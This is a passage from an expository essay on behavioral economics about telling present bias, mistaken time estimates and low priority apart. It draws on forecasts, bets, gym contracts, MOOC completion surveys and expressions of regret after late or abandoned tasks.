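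Akagi and Kurashima prove that for every δ there is a threshold for β. Below it, some combination of goal and reward will make the person quit partway. Above it, she either never starts or sees the task through, whatever the goal and reward. For a two-day task with these costs, their condition for possible abandonment reduces to

β + β²δ < 1

The threshold is about 0.62 when δ is 1, 0.64 when δ is 0.9 and 0.73 when δ is 0.5. Someone with a β of 0.7 would never give up such a task midway if she were otherwise patient, with a δ of 0.9 or 1, but she might if her δ were 0.5, meaning that each period of waiting halved the value of what came after it. In the model, steady impatience makes people less likely to start a task, but without present bias they never quit one partway.

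The threshold also depends on the task. It approaches 1 when cramming is hardly more tiring than steady work, so even a slight present bias can then lead someone to let the work pile up and quit. Akagi and Kurashima's result is therefore of little use for measuring a person's β from an abandoned task. An observer would need to know the person's δ and how their effort rises with the pace of work, and would have to be sure that they had not, like Nora, discovered that the job was bigger than they thought.

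### Expecting to have more time later

People who take on too much often agree to things well in advance. *When Do You Want It?* (Lynch and Zauberman, 2006) summarizes experiments that the pair published in 2005 on how people expect their spare time and money to change. They use "slack" to mean the time or money a person thinks she will have left for a task after meeting her other goals.

On average, participants expected to have more spare time in the future than they had now, but not more spare money. They were also willing to give considerably more time to something worthwhile in a month than tomorrow, but this was not true of money. A general tendency to delay giving would not explain that difference. Participants who expected to have more money later, but not more time, were more willing to put off giving money than giving time. This is the best evidence that expectations about spare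 time and money drive the choices, although present bias could still add to the effect.

Lynch and Zauberman call the result the "Yes … Damn!" effect. In January, a person agrees to give a talk in March that she would refuse if it were tomorrow. In March she is just as busy as she was in January. Her two reactions put bounds on the talk's value, much as starting and stopping did for Nora. Suppose the talk takes five days to prepare and she expected a day in March to be worth one unit to her. Her "yes" shows that the talk was worth more than five units. If a day in March is actually worth two units, and she would now cancel if she decently could, the talk is worth less than ten units. She estimated the preparation time correctly but underestimated how much her time in March would be worth to her.

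People do not learn from this. Lynch and Zauberman report that people predict their spare time much less accurately than their spare money. Two neighbouring days look equally free from a distance, and the first begins to look busier than the second only as it approaches. Someone who postpones a task by a day therefore keeps expecting the next day to be freer.

Lynch and Zauberman discuss another reason people agree to distant tasks, which is that they think about how attractive a distant event is and how practical a near one is. In an experiment by Liberman and Trope, Israeli students chose between interesting assignments in English and duller ones in Hebrew, their native language. They tended to pick the easier Hebrew assignments for work due within a week and the interesting English ones for work due much later in the term. A student who then struggled with the English assignment would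 look overcommitted. Her choice would still be good evidence that the topic appealed to her, but not that she had weighed the effort.

### Choosing the tasks that look cheapest

Someone who chooses among offers of work tends to pick the ones she has underestimated, just as people repaint their kitchen cabinets only if the job looks quick. Suppose Leah is a freelance editor and every manuscript she is offered takes ten days. She can't tell this from a sample chapter, so she estimates eight days for half of them and twelve for the other half. Across all the manuscripts she looks at, her estimates are right on average.

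Each month she is offered two manuscripts and takes the one that looks quicker. Three times out of four, at least one looks like an eight-day job. Her average estimate for the manuscripts she accepts is therefore 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9 days, and they overrun by a day on average. If she chooses from five manuscripts instead of two, the average overrun is almost 1.9 days. Having more offers makes her look like a worse judge of time, although her judgement is the same. Economists call a closely related effect the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

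Leah's underestimates add up when she fills her calendar. If she has 24 working days and accepts three manuscripts that each look like eight days of work but take ten, she will have to deliver late or drop one. If she drops one, an observer can infer at most that she would rather lose that manuscript than either of the others. She may still value all three highly.

An observer who saw only the manuscripts Leah accepted would conclude that she suffers from the planning fallacy. He could check by finding out how long the manuscripts she rejected took other editors who work at her speed. If selection is the whole explanation, she should have overestimated those. With two offers a month, her average estimate for them is eleven days. If she generally underestimates, the rejected manuscripts should also have taken longer on average than she thought, unless the selection effect is strong enough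 to hide this.

### Asking people what they mean to do

Many people register for free online courses and few finish, so these courses offer a large sample of unfinished work. Reich (2014), in *MOOC Completion and Retention in the Context of Student Intent*, studied nine massive open online courses (MOOCs) that Harvard University offered in 2013 and 2014. On average, about 6 percent of registrants earned a certificate. Critics took such figures as a sign of failure, while defenders replied that many registrants had only wanted to look around.

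Reich could check this because a survey at the start of each course asked people whether they planned to earn a certificate, complete some activities without earning one, or only browse, or had not decided. Reich compared the answers with the courses' activity records and averaged the completion rates across the nine courses. In a follow-up in Education Week (2014), Reich instead pooled all the respondents, which gives lower figures because the largest course had a low completion rate.

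| Stated plan | Respondents | Earned a certificate (course average) | Earned a certificate (pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a certificate | 44,534 | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Undecided | 11,826 | 10% | 6.9% |
| Complete some activities | 20,709 | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Browse | 2,636 | 5.9% | 3.7% |

In the pooled figures, about a third of the respondents who left without a certificate had never planned to earn one, and another sixth had been undecided. Just over half had meant to finish. Without the survey, these three groups could not be told apart.

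People who planned to earn a certificate and people who planned only to browse look much the same even in the detailed activity records. In every group, people were most likely to leave in the first few days and less likely to leave in the middle of the course. Those who planned to earn a certificate left at a lower rate throughout. Half of them were still active about a third of the way through, while half of the browsers had left by a tenth of the way through. But Reich found that the groups' rates rose and fell together, so the day a particular person left is weak evidence of what she had planned.

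Nearly four in five of those who planned to finish did not, and a stated plan is different from how much someone values carrying it out. Plans also changed in the other direction. The 1,910 people who earned a certificate without having said they meant to accounted for 18 percent of all the certificates respondents earned. In *Grit and Intention*, Wang and Baker found that grit, a measure of general persistence, predicted completion about as well as the intention to complete did, and independently of it. Two people with the same plan may therefore have quite different chances of finishing.

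On average, only 27 percent of registrants answered the survey. They were far more likely to finish than the rest, so the table describes the keener registrants.

The survey also doesn't explain why people who meant to finish gave up. They may have underestimated the work, run short of time, found the course disappointing or learned what they needed by the fourth week. Harvard surveyed people at the end of the courses, but few replied, and most who did were satisfied students who had stayed to the end. Reich suggested predicting when someone has just stopped and asking her why at that point. Also asking how much work she thought was left would supply the second of the two estimates that the reasoning about Nora requires.

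## What do forecasts made beforehand add?

Reich asked people at the start of their courses what they planned to do, and so learned what leaving a course unfinished had meant to them. A client can similarly ask a consultant, before she begins, when she expects to deliver. If she answers sincerely, he learns how late she planned to be, which he can't tell from the delivery date alone.

In the earlier model of a report due on day T, the consultant plans to finish b/c days after the deadline. Call the day on which she expects to finish F. Then

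F − T = b/c

If she delivers on day D, her lateness is the sum of what she planned and the error in her forecast:

D − T = (F − T) + (D − F)

Ana would have forecast delivery on day 21, and Ruth on day 27. Their reports were due on day 20, and both delivered on day 27. Ana therefore planned to be one day late and misjudged her delivery date by six days, while Ruth planned to be seven days late and forecast correctly. The client also knows that both started on day 15, so he can infer that Ana expected six days of work and Ruth expected twelve.

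In the coursework study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students forecast that they would finish a week before the deadline. They took about five days longer than that but still finished about two days early, so a willingness to miss the deadline was not the reason for the delay.

A forecast still gives only the ratio b/c, and a single date doesn't show how sure the person is. A consultant who gives herself a 60 percent chance of finishing by day 20 has accepted a 40 percent risk of missing that date, and her forecast may have been sound even if she misses it. This is one reason to ask for probabilities, as Manski recommended.

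A forecast also records only what she wanted when she made it. A naive present-biased person who forecasts day 20 is sincere, but on day 19 she wants something else. To tell whether that happened, the client needs to know the source of the error in her forecast.

### Starting late and taking longer

Suppose Ines and Petra each expect to start a report on day 15, write for five days and deliver on day 20. Both deliver on day 27. Ines starts on day 15 as planned but takes twelve days. Petra doesn't start until day 22 and then takes five. Each forecast was wrong by seven days, and in each case

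forecast error = (actual start − expected start) + (actual time taken − expected time taken)

Ines was wrong only about the time taken, which suggests that she misjudged how long the report would take. The client should first check how many of the twelve days she spent on it. If she lost four of them to a sick child, the writing took eight days and she underestimated it by three. She may also have decided halfway through to write a better report than she first intended, in which case the extra days reflect her standards as well as her estimate.

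Petra's duration estimate was exactly right, so her late start needs another explanation. It may be present bias, forgetting, another client's demands or a change in her priorities. A late start can also come from underestimating how long the previous job would take.

The client could learn more by asking Petra for a new forecast every day. If she is procrastinating naively, she will say each day that she will start tomorrow. If another client has hired her for the week, she will name day 22 and keep to it. But someone like Emma, who is too hopeful about how free tomorrow will be, would also keep saying "tomorrow". The client also can't detect forgetting this way, because asking reminds Petra of the report.

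A laboratory experiment can separate these errors more cleanly. Koepcke (*Choice Misprediction*, 2022) registered a five-session experiment in which people transcribe blurry Greek sentences of 21, 28 or 35 characters for pay. Participants see sample sentences and estimate how likely they are to get each length. They also predict how many sentences they would choose to transcribe at various wages if they knew the length. If someone gets the length she had in mind and still chooses to transcribe fewer sentences than she predicted, a wrong belief about the length cannot be the reason.

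### Betting on one's own behaviour

People can name a date without thinking hard about it, so economists often prefer to infer forecasts from choices with money at stake. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that bets can reveal mistaken beliefs, even to an observer who initially knows little about a person's preferences.

Their simplest example is a fair coin that has just come up heads six times. A person can bet on tails, which wins her a dollar with probability 0.45 if tails comes next, or on heads, which wins her a dollar with probability 0.55 if heads comes next. Because the coin is fair, heads is the better bet. If she bets on tails, either a dollar is worth more to her when a coin lands on tails, which is absurd, or she wrongly believes that tails is more likely. An observer who finds this mistake can allow for it when interpreting her other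 choices. In an earlier paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they summarize the method as finding a setting where the preferences are obvious, inferring beliefs from the bets, and then using those beliefs to infer preferences where they are less obvious.

The same method could work for a deadline. The client offers the consultant a few dollars, and she chooses beforehand whether to receive them for delivering by day 20 or for delivering later. Her choice shows which she thinks is more likely, provided the payment is too small to change what she does and she prefers to attach it to something she will do rather than something she won't.

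Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a person who bets that she will exercise but always watches television instead. She would commit to exercising in advance if she could. Her bet, her behavior and her wish to commit are consistent if she wants her future self to exercise and overestimates her self-control. Without the bet, an observer might think she had always expected to watch television.

The size of the payment matters because a bet can become a reason to act. The naive consultant with a β of 0.7 again has a day of checking to do. On day 19, doing it feels like 10 units of effort and putting it off for a day feels like 8.4, so she prefers to wait by 1.6 units. If a bet later pays her 1 unit for finishing on time, that payment feels like only 0.7. She takes the bet, puts off the checking and loses, and the client learns that she was wrong about herself. If the bet pays 3 units, the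 payment feels like 2.1, so she does the checking and wins, and the client never finds out that she would have been late without the bet.

Someone who foresees her present bias may respond to a much smaller bet. Suppose she knows she would otherwise do the checking on day 21, so on day 19 waiting feels like 9.8 units. A payment of 0.3 units is then enough to make her work that day, and she has good reason to accept the bet to commit herself.

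Bets are also hard to interpret when the person's choice depends on chance. Someone who exercises only a quarter of the time may bet that she will exercise because she wants the extra incentive. Kőszegi and Rabin say they could not find a way to measure beliefs in such cases. Bets can also mislead when the person already has something at stake in the outcome. A consultant who will lose her fee if she is late will need money more in that case, so she might bet on being late as insurance, even though she expects to be on time.

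Even a clear misprediction doesn't show which of a person's wishes an observer should trust. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who expects and wants to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it when the time comes. Her later choice is the better guide to her interests if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan she still believed in. Similarly, when a consultant puts off her checking and loses her bet, the loss doesn't show whether she failed to foresee how tired she would be or gave in to a temptation that she will regret.

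### Gym contracts as forecasts

Some ordinary purchases imply a forecast of the buyer's own effort. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. At two of the clubs, people could pay a flat monthly fee, usually $70 to $85 without a company subsidy, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. At $10 a visit, a $70 fee saves money only for someone who goes more than seven times a month.

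Gym members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 per expected visit. Four in five monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit. On average, these members could have saved about $600 of the roughly $1,400 they paid the club. An observer who saw only the contract and assumed that members had chosen it sensibly would conclude that they went nearly twice as often as they did.

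The contract alone doesn't prove that gym members expected to go often. A member who knows that she tends to skip exercise might deliberately choose a flat fee because each visit is free once she has paid it. She might also dislike paying at every visit, or a salesman might have pressed her to sign. DellaVigna and Malmendier list which facts each of these explanations can account for. They also report users' own forecasts, which were 9.5 visits a month, compared with actual attendance of 4.17. Commitment and sales pressure cannot explain this gap, although they can explain the choice of an expensive contract.

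Two explanations in their list can account for it. People may overestimate their future self-control, or how efficiently they will get through unpleasant or time-consuming activities. A member who expects to be more disciplined next month and a member who expects her evenings to be freer might both predict nine or ten visits. The forecasts show that members were mistaken about themselves, but not which of these mistakes they made.

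### Predicted and actual work

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) used a task that leaves less room for mistaken time estimates. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcriptions to do, immediately and on later dates, at various wages. They also predicted what they would choose when those dates arrived.

Suppose a participant would assign herself 50 tasks for next week, but chooses only 45 at the same wage when the work is immediate. The difference of five tasks is evidence of present bias. She foresaw this drop if she predicted that she would choose 45, but not if she predicted 50. An observer who knew only that she did 45 tasks couldn't tell whether her choice had changed or whether she had foreseen the change.

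Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any later date, which corresponds to a β of 0.83. Their predictions showed little evidence that they expected this. Passing moods also complicated the predictions, since Augenblick and Rabin found that people wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks if they decided right after a round of work rather than before it. A worker may give a client a different completion date at the end of a hard day than in the morning.

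Researchers usually pay for correct predictions so that people take them seriously, but this creates the same problem as bets. A participant who has predicted 50 tasks may do 50 to earn the bonus, and one who foresees her own bias may predict 50 to make herself do them. Fedyk (2016), in an early version of *Asymmetric Naïveté*, guarded against this by paying only 10 to 40 cents for a correct prediction and leaving half of the participants' predictions unrewarded. The results were much the same with and without the reward. If a prediction does work as a commitment, it comes true, so this problem would tend to hide mistaken beliefs rather than create false signs of them.

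Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, asked people to predict other participants' choices as well as their own. Participants' actual behaviour implied a β of 0.82. Their predictions about themselves implied a β of 1.03, meaning they expected no present bias, and their predictions about others implied 0.87. They evidently knew that people tend to put off unpleasant work but thought themselves an exception. People with a larger gap between the two predictions also tended to be more optimistic, compared with others, about how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have.

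The early version also contains a classroom survey that is closer to the consultant's situation. On the first day of an accounting course at the University of San Francisco, Fedyk asked 57 students about a small preparatory task. They had to choose a company to analyze, download its financial statements and email their choice to the instructor by April 2. No two students could have the same company, so they had good reason to be quick.

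| | Average days before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Students' forecasts for themselves | 22 |
| Students' forecasts for their classmates | 9 |
| Actual emails | 7 |

The job was short, so most of the two-week error must have come from starting late and very little from underestimating the work. The forecasts are also evidence against low priority as an explanation. About a quarter of the students sent the email after the deadline, but on average the class had meant to send it three weeks early. The survey was anonymous, so Fedyk could compare only averages, and a few students may have planned to be late and said so.

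A forecast about other people is a useful check on a forecast about oneself. If a consultant says that her colleagues usually deliver similar reports a week late but that she will deliver on time, she has the distributional information that Kahneman and Tversky thought planners neglect, but has chosen not to apply it to herself.

Some experiments find more self-knowledge. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) ran a similar online experiment with 115 people over three days. Participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later day. They had predicted a 10 percent drop, so they foresaw roughly three quarters of the actual drop. Estimates of β were 0.70 to 0.79 for behaviour and 0.80 to 0.88 for predictions.

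Cerrone and colleagues criticize the earlier studies for assuming that people are equally present-biased about money and effort. They found present bias about effort but hardly any about money. But in their own data, that assumption makes people look more self-aware than they are, so it probably doesn't explain why the earlier studies found so little awareness. The difference in time horizon might explain it, since it is presumably easier to predict one's choices for tomorrow than for next week. Forecasts of when a report will be finished are usually made weeks ahead, so the earlier studies' finding of little awareness is more relevant to them.

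### Estimates shaped by wishes

So far, we have used forecasts to separate what a person believes from what she wants. This works less well if she believes she will finish by a certain date partly because she wants to.

In *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions*, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) compared taxpayers who expected a refund with those who did not. People who expected a refund had more to gain from filing early. This incentive led them to predict that they would file early, but they did not file correspondingly earlier.

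If wanting to finish early makes people promise earlier dates without making them much faster, the people who miss their forecasts by the most may include those who care most about finishing.

Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, offer an explanation of why people would underestimate the work ahead of them. In their model, a person has to finish a task of uncertain size over two periods. She feels better now if she expects little work later, but this optimism leads her to do too little in the first period and leave too much for the second. Her beliefs in the model are the ones that make her best off overall, counting both the pleasure of optimism and the poor planning it causes.

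A simple case shows why those beliefs are too optimistic. Suppose a job has 12 pages, and writing n pages in a day takes n² units of effort. Someone who knows the length writes six pages on each of two days, which takes 72 units in all. Someone who believes there are only 10 pages writes five on the first day and has to write seven on the second, which takes 74 units, or 2 more. But on the first evening she expects only 25 units of effort the next day, whereas the better-informed person expects 36. If looking forward to an easier day is worth even a fifth of that difference to her, she gains from being wrong. Larger errors soon leave her worse off. If she believes there are six pages, she writes three and then nine, which takes 18 more units than if she had known the length.

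The model predicts that people will make more optimistic forecasts when they are paid to finish quickly and less optimistic ones when they are paid for accuracy. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite evidence from 1997 for both effects, including the work of Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald. A theory in which people simply overweight today's effort gives no reason to expect either effect, because it usually assumes that they judge the size of the task correctly.

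Some of the other support for the model has weakened. The model also predicts that people will set themselves deadlines, and that these will help less than deadlines set by others. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported this in 2002, but *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated one of their studies with adult participants and did not get the same results.

### Forgetting bad news about the workload

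Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2024), in *Motivated Procrastination*, tested directly whether people convince themselves that their workload will be light and then put off work because of it. The 367 participants attended three online sessions, two weeks apart. To receive any pay, they had to turn six-digit sequences into letters by the end of the third session, using a code that changed each time. Two thirds found this unpleasant. Everyone had to do 40 sequences plus between 8 and 80 more, a number that the experimenters assigned at random and did not reveal until the last session.

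In the first session, each participant learned how many of three other people in her group of ten had more work than she did and how many had less. This hint was bad news if most of them had less. Two weeks later, the experimenters reminded some participants of the hint but not others. They then asked everyone how likely it was that their extra load was 40 sequences or fewer, and paid for accuracy. Before the hint, the right answer was 50 percent.

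| Hint in the first session | Average answer if reminded | Average answer if not reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 41% | 51% |
| Good news | 58% | 57% |

Without a reminder, people who had received bad news answered almost as if they had never heard it, while good news still influenced answers after the full two weeks. Ordinary forgetting should have weakened both effects, so the difference suggests that people were more willing to forget the bad news. This difference did not appear when they had to remember a hint about the proportion of coloured dots in a picture, where neither answer was more welcome.

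Selective memory was only part of the error. Even people who had just seen the reminder gave the hint too little weight, so they were too optimistic after bad news and too pessimistic after good news.

After asking for these beliefs, the experimenters unexpectedly let participants do up to 40 sequences right away and leave the rest for the last session. Because participants didn't know about this offer beforehand, they could not have adjusted their stated beliefs to excuse putting off the work. On average they did about 30 sequences that day. Cordes and colleagues estimate that each 10-point rise in the belief that the load was light led people to do 2.3 fewer.

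The effect is modest, and the estimate assumes that the hint and the reminder changed how much people did only by changing what they believed. A reminder of bad news might also make people feel that they ought to get on with the work. But the design does rule out present bias, the usual explanation for this kind of delay, because the experimenters assigned the hints and reminders at random, so the groups should have been equally present-biased. The people who did less were planning reasonably for the smaller job they believed they had.

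The optimism also persisted. By the third session, just before people learned the truth, their answers had hardly changed on average, and 42.5 percent of people gave exactly the same answer as two weeks earlier.

The earlier model treated the duration estimate d̂ as independent of what the consultant wants, but these findings show that it can depend on those wants. Ana may have expected six days of work because she had let herself forget that her last report took twelve. Her completion forecast would still measure the lateness she planned and was willing to accept, which was one day, because she believed the forecast and acted on it. But the other six days of lateness would have come partly from a preference, her wish for the work to be short.

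This preference is different from low priority. Someone who doesn't intend to write the report gains no comfort from believing that it will be quick. If she doesn't care about it, she may estimate carelessly, but carelessness alone would make her guess too high about as often as too low. A hopeful estimate therefore suggests that she expected to do the work. It doesn't show that she valued the result, because someone who dreads a compulsory task also hopes that it will be short. Participants in Cordes and colleagues' experiment, for example, had no use for the letters they typed and only wanted to be paid.

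### Dates given to win approval

All of this assumes that the forecast is sincere. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) distinguishes two ways planners arrive at time and cost estimates that are too low. They may be deluded and believe their own estimates, often because they take the inside view. Or they may deceive others by presenting estimates they know are too low, because an honest one might lose them the project.

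The calculation at the start of this section gives the wrong answer when the stated forecast is dishonest. Suppose the consultant tells the client that she will deliver on day 20, privately expects to deliver on day 24, and delivers on day 27. She misjudged the work by three days and already expected the other four when she signed the contract. A client who takes her word as her forecast will conclude that she planned to be on time and misjudged the work by all seven days.

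A private forecast can separate deception from honest mistakes. If someone with no connection to the client asks a bidder for a date in confidence, naming an early one won't help her win the contract. The gap between her public and private dates measures the deception, and the gap between her private date and the actual delivery measures the honest mistake. Fedyk's students gave their forecasts anonymously and had nobody to impress, yet their forecasts were still about two weeks too early. So people make large errors even without a motive to deceive, though a survey of students cannot show how common deception is among people bidding for contracts.

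Another possible test is to pay for accuracy, since a person who knows the real date can earn the money by stating it. But the result is harder to interpret, because payment may also make a wishful planner more realistic or a careless one think harder, and a large payment may lead the planner to work faster to meet her forecast. It is more informative to collect three dates: the one she gives the client, one she gives in confidence for no reward, and one she gives in confidence for a small reward for accuracy. If the date changes when she gives it in confidence without a reward, she was adjusting it for the client. If it changes only when she is paid for accuracy, she was probably being hopeful or careless.

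Both tests depend on the planner still knowing the difference between what she says and what she thinks. A planner who has defended an early opening date to committees for three years may have come to believe it. Her private forecast would then match her public one, and the test would classify the date as a mistaken estimate even though she first gave it to deceive.

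## What does regret afterwards show?

Once the report is late, a client who never asked the consultant for a forecast can still ask her whether she regrets the delay. What he learns depends on the kind of regret he asks about, because the three explanations predict different answers.

| | Mistaken estimate | Low priority | Present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wish it had been finished on time" | Yes | Only if it had cost her nothing | Yes |
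| "I wish I had started earlier" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I would choose differently knowing only what I knew then" | No | No | Yes |

Ana, who expected six days of work and needed twelve, wishes she had started on day 8. But if she again believed the report needed six days, she would again start on day 15. Ruth, who planned to be a week late, would have liked the client to have the report on day 20, but she would not have given up her seven free days for that.

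The present-biased consultant put off her checking on day 19 only because the effort would have fallen on that day. Once that day has passed, she no longer gives its effort extra weight. She compares the 10 units of effort that checking on day 19 would have taken with the 12 units for a day's delay, and wishes she had not waited, even judging only by what she knew then.

Sincere regret therefore counts against indifference, since someone who gave the report no weight would not wish it finished. It is much less help in telling a wrong estimate from present bias, because both lead people to wish they had started earlier. Only the last question in the table separates them, and it is the hardest to answer truthfully. The consultant has to remember what she believed on day 15, and people tend to reconstruct such beliefs from how they feel now. ScienceBlog's *After good or bad events, people forget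 how they thought they'd feel* describes research by Meyvis, Ratner and Levav that found this bias in people's memories of their predictions. The word "knew" is also ambiguous. If Ana had records of her last ten reports and ignored them, she may say that she knew enough to choose differently, which is the same answer the present-biased consultant would give.

Even Ruth may regret her choice. When she delivers on day 27, she has used up her free days and has to deal with an angry client. If a free day now seems worth half what it did when she made her plan, she will wish she had been 3.5 days late instead of seven, even though she got exactly what she chose.

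### Students who want to procrastinate less

Fischer (1999), in *Read This Paper Even Later*, argues that regret about not having worked harder earlier is not in itself a sign of a problem, because everyone would like to have had more time or less work. She finds it more telling when a person wishes she would behave differently from how she expects to. Before starting, Ana has no such wish because she expects to be nearly on time, and Ruth has none because she expects to be late and is content with that. A fully naive procrastinator doesn't have it either, because she believes she will do the work tomorrow. The wish therefore points to people who put things off when they would rather not, and who at least partly know it.

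Solomon and Rothblum (1984), in *Academic procrastination*, asked 342 college students how much they wanted to reduce their procrastination on several kinds of academic work. According to UBC Sauder's *Procrastination Assessment Scale for Students (PASS)*, the five-point scale runs from "do not want to decrease" to "definitely want to decrease". Young (1991) reports that 65 percent wanted to procrastinate less on term papers, 62.2 percent on exams and 55.1 percent on weekly reading. About half of the students called procrastination at least a moderate problem for them.

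Later surveys with the same questions gave similar results. In *I'll Go to the Library Later*, Onwuegbuzie and Jiao cite one in which 65 to 72 percent of graduate students wanted to procrastinate less, and another in which 55 to 60 percent of African-American undergraduates wanted to.

Fischer takes the 1984 answers as evidence of failures of self-control, which is plausible for many of the students. Those who reported more procrastination also took more of their self-paced quizzes late in the semester, so their answers reflected real behavior. Their reasons also fit Fischer's reading. Onwuegbuzie and Jiao report that between 19 and 47 percent of Solomon and Rothblum's students endorsed reasons related to disliking the task, and present bias matters most when the work is unpleasant. But people also put off unpleasant work because they don't think it is worth much.

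The question has two weaknesses as a test. It is about a general tendency rather than plans for a particular paper, so a student who started her last three papers too late because she underestimated how long they would take could give the same answer as one who lacked self-control. It also leaves out what the student would have to give up, and some of the many people who would like to procrastinate less if it required no sacrifice would not give up a Saturday to do it.

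### Regret after bad luck

Regret can depend heavily on events outside a person's control, as a survey about money shows. In *Saving Regret*, Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79, asking whether they would save more, less or about the same if they could redo their spending and saving since around age 45. They found that 58.5 percent wished they had saved more, and fewer than 2 percent wished they had saved less.

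People who described themselves as procrastinators were about as likely as others to wish they had saved more, although many economists would blame procrastination for that regret. A set of questions about planning, motivation and putting things off explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in regret, while financial shocks explained considerably more. Among people who had suffered an unexpected setback, such as unemployment or illness, and had no unexpected gain, 73.4 percent wished they had saved more. Among those who had only had good surprises, such as an inheritance, the figure was 36.2 percent.

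Börsch-Supan and colleagues point out that a fully rational person who saved sensibly and was then unlucky would have no regret, because her choice was the best one given what she knew. They doubt that many people are that rational. Their question about regret also lets people redo the past without asking them to forget what happened, so the answers can reflect hindsight. It measures something close to "I wish I had started earlier" and is weak evidence about whether the original choice was wrong.

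The same thing can happen with a report. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the consultant's child will fall ill and make her a week late, in which case she would lose 25 units. Starting a week early would prevent this, but she would have to give up 7 units of other things. The expected loss from illness is only 2.5 units, so she is right not to start early. If the child does fall ill, she will have lost 25 units when she could have given up only 7, and she will wish she had started earlier. A client would be wrong to treat that wish as an admission of poor planning or weak will.

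Bad luck doesn't rule out a mistaken estimate, though. Some of the people who regretted saving too little may have underestimated the risk of losing their job, much as planners leave out the mishaps that delay them. Börsch-Supan and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which people made this mistake and which judged the risk correctly but were unlucky.

The survey also doesn't show that present bias hardly matters for saving. It relied on people's own descriptions of how much they procrastinate, and some of the questions barely distinguished between them. For example, 77 percent said they put off things they should do "some time". The measure of shocks may also have picked up some of the effect of procrastination. People were asked to report only setbacks that had left their finances worse than expected, so a procrastinator with no savings would have reported a spell of unemployment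 that someone with ample savings might not have.

A comparison with Singapore avoids part of this difficulty. Workers and employers there must together pay about 37 percent of earnings into savings accounts, so people have much less opportunity to put off saving. Börsch-Supan, Hurd and Rohwedder (2024), in a brief also called *Saving Regret*, report that 54 percent of Americans aged 60 to 74 and 46 percent of Singaporeans regretted not having saved more. Among people who reported no shocks, regret was almost equally common in the two countries. If procrastination caused much of the regret, we would expect compulsory saving to have reduced it in that group as well. The countries differ in many other ways, but Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan (2026), in *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore*, also conclude that regret in both had more to do with shocks than with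 procrastination.

### Regret that costs nothing to express

People can say "I wish I had saved more" without committing to anything, so Börsch-Supan and colleagues tried to find out how much of the regret was just talk. They gave a random half of the people answer options that mentioned the trade-off ("spend less and save more") and the other half options that left it out. Mentioning it lowered the share expressing regret by 5.7 percentage points. They also asked everyone who expressed regret what they would have spent less on, and let them take their answer back if they could not have cut anything, which 8 percent did.

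These reductions are fairly small, and when the researchers questioned many of the same people again about a year and a half later, 77 percent gave the same answer as before. But the respondents were answering an online questionnaire and had nobody to placate. A consultant who has kept a client waiting for a week is expected to apologize, and Ruth will do so as readily as Ana. Either woman's apology may show that she wants to keep the client, or just that she is polite.

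The client can use the follow-up question too, by asking the consultant what she would have given up to start on day 8. Ana can name a few free days she would gladly have traded, while Ruth, if she is honest, will find that she wouldn't have given up any of hers.

### Playing down a goal after failing

Regret may be weak evidence that someone cared, and its absence is also weak evidence that she didn't, because people who fail at something often decide that it was not worth having.

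*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarizes six experiments by Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, with 1,304 participants in the United States and Norway. In most of them, people took a practice round of a cognitive test, and the experimenters gave them random feedback. Half were told they were in the bottom 20 percent and half that they were in the top 20 percent, according to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* Everyone then predicted how they would feel if they came in the top 10 percent on the real test.

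People who thought they had done badly expected a top score to make them less happy than the others did. They also said that their performance had little to do with who they were or with their future success. When the experimenters then told everyone that they had earned a top score, both groups were equally happy. Those who had played down the test had misjudged how much they would enjoy doing well on it. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

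Someone who abandons a report and then says it never mattered may be protecting herself in the same way, and may also be protecting her reputation. Ferrari, a psychologist quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, says that chronic procrastinators would rather have others think they lack effort than ability. Saying "I didn't really try" is more flattering than admitting inability, but it sounds the same as saying the work was a low priority.

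Failure may also change what a person wants, not only what she says. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2019), in *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, had 66 hungry participants rate snacks and then squeeze a handgrip to win them. Some snacks required more force than the participants could produce. Afterwards, people rated the snacks they had tried and failed to win lower than those they had won. The effect was small, less than half as large as the effect of having chosen to try for a snack. But in the statistical model that best fitted the data, these changes carried over into later decisions about which snacks to work for, where people would have lost food by misrepresenting their preferences.

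The consultant's denial may therefore be accurate about what she values when she makes it but wrong about what she valued when she started. To learn what she valued then, a client would do better to rely on something she said or did before she failed.

### Paying, repairing and finishing anyway

Vinckier and colleagues note that many researchers trust choices more than ratings because choices have consequences, while people can fake a rating to look good. The consultant can also show her regret by giving something up.

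Suppose the client loses patience on day 24 and cancels the $2,000 contract with three days of work left. The consultant offers to finish for $1,700, giving up $300 to recover the chance. The offer shows only that she values $1,700 more than three days of her time, and she might make it without caring about the report at all. If she offered to finish for less than she could earn elsewhere in those three days, she would have to value something besides the fee.

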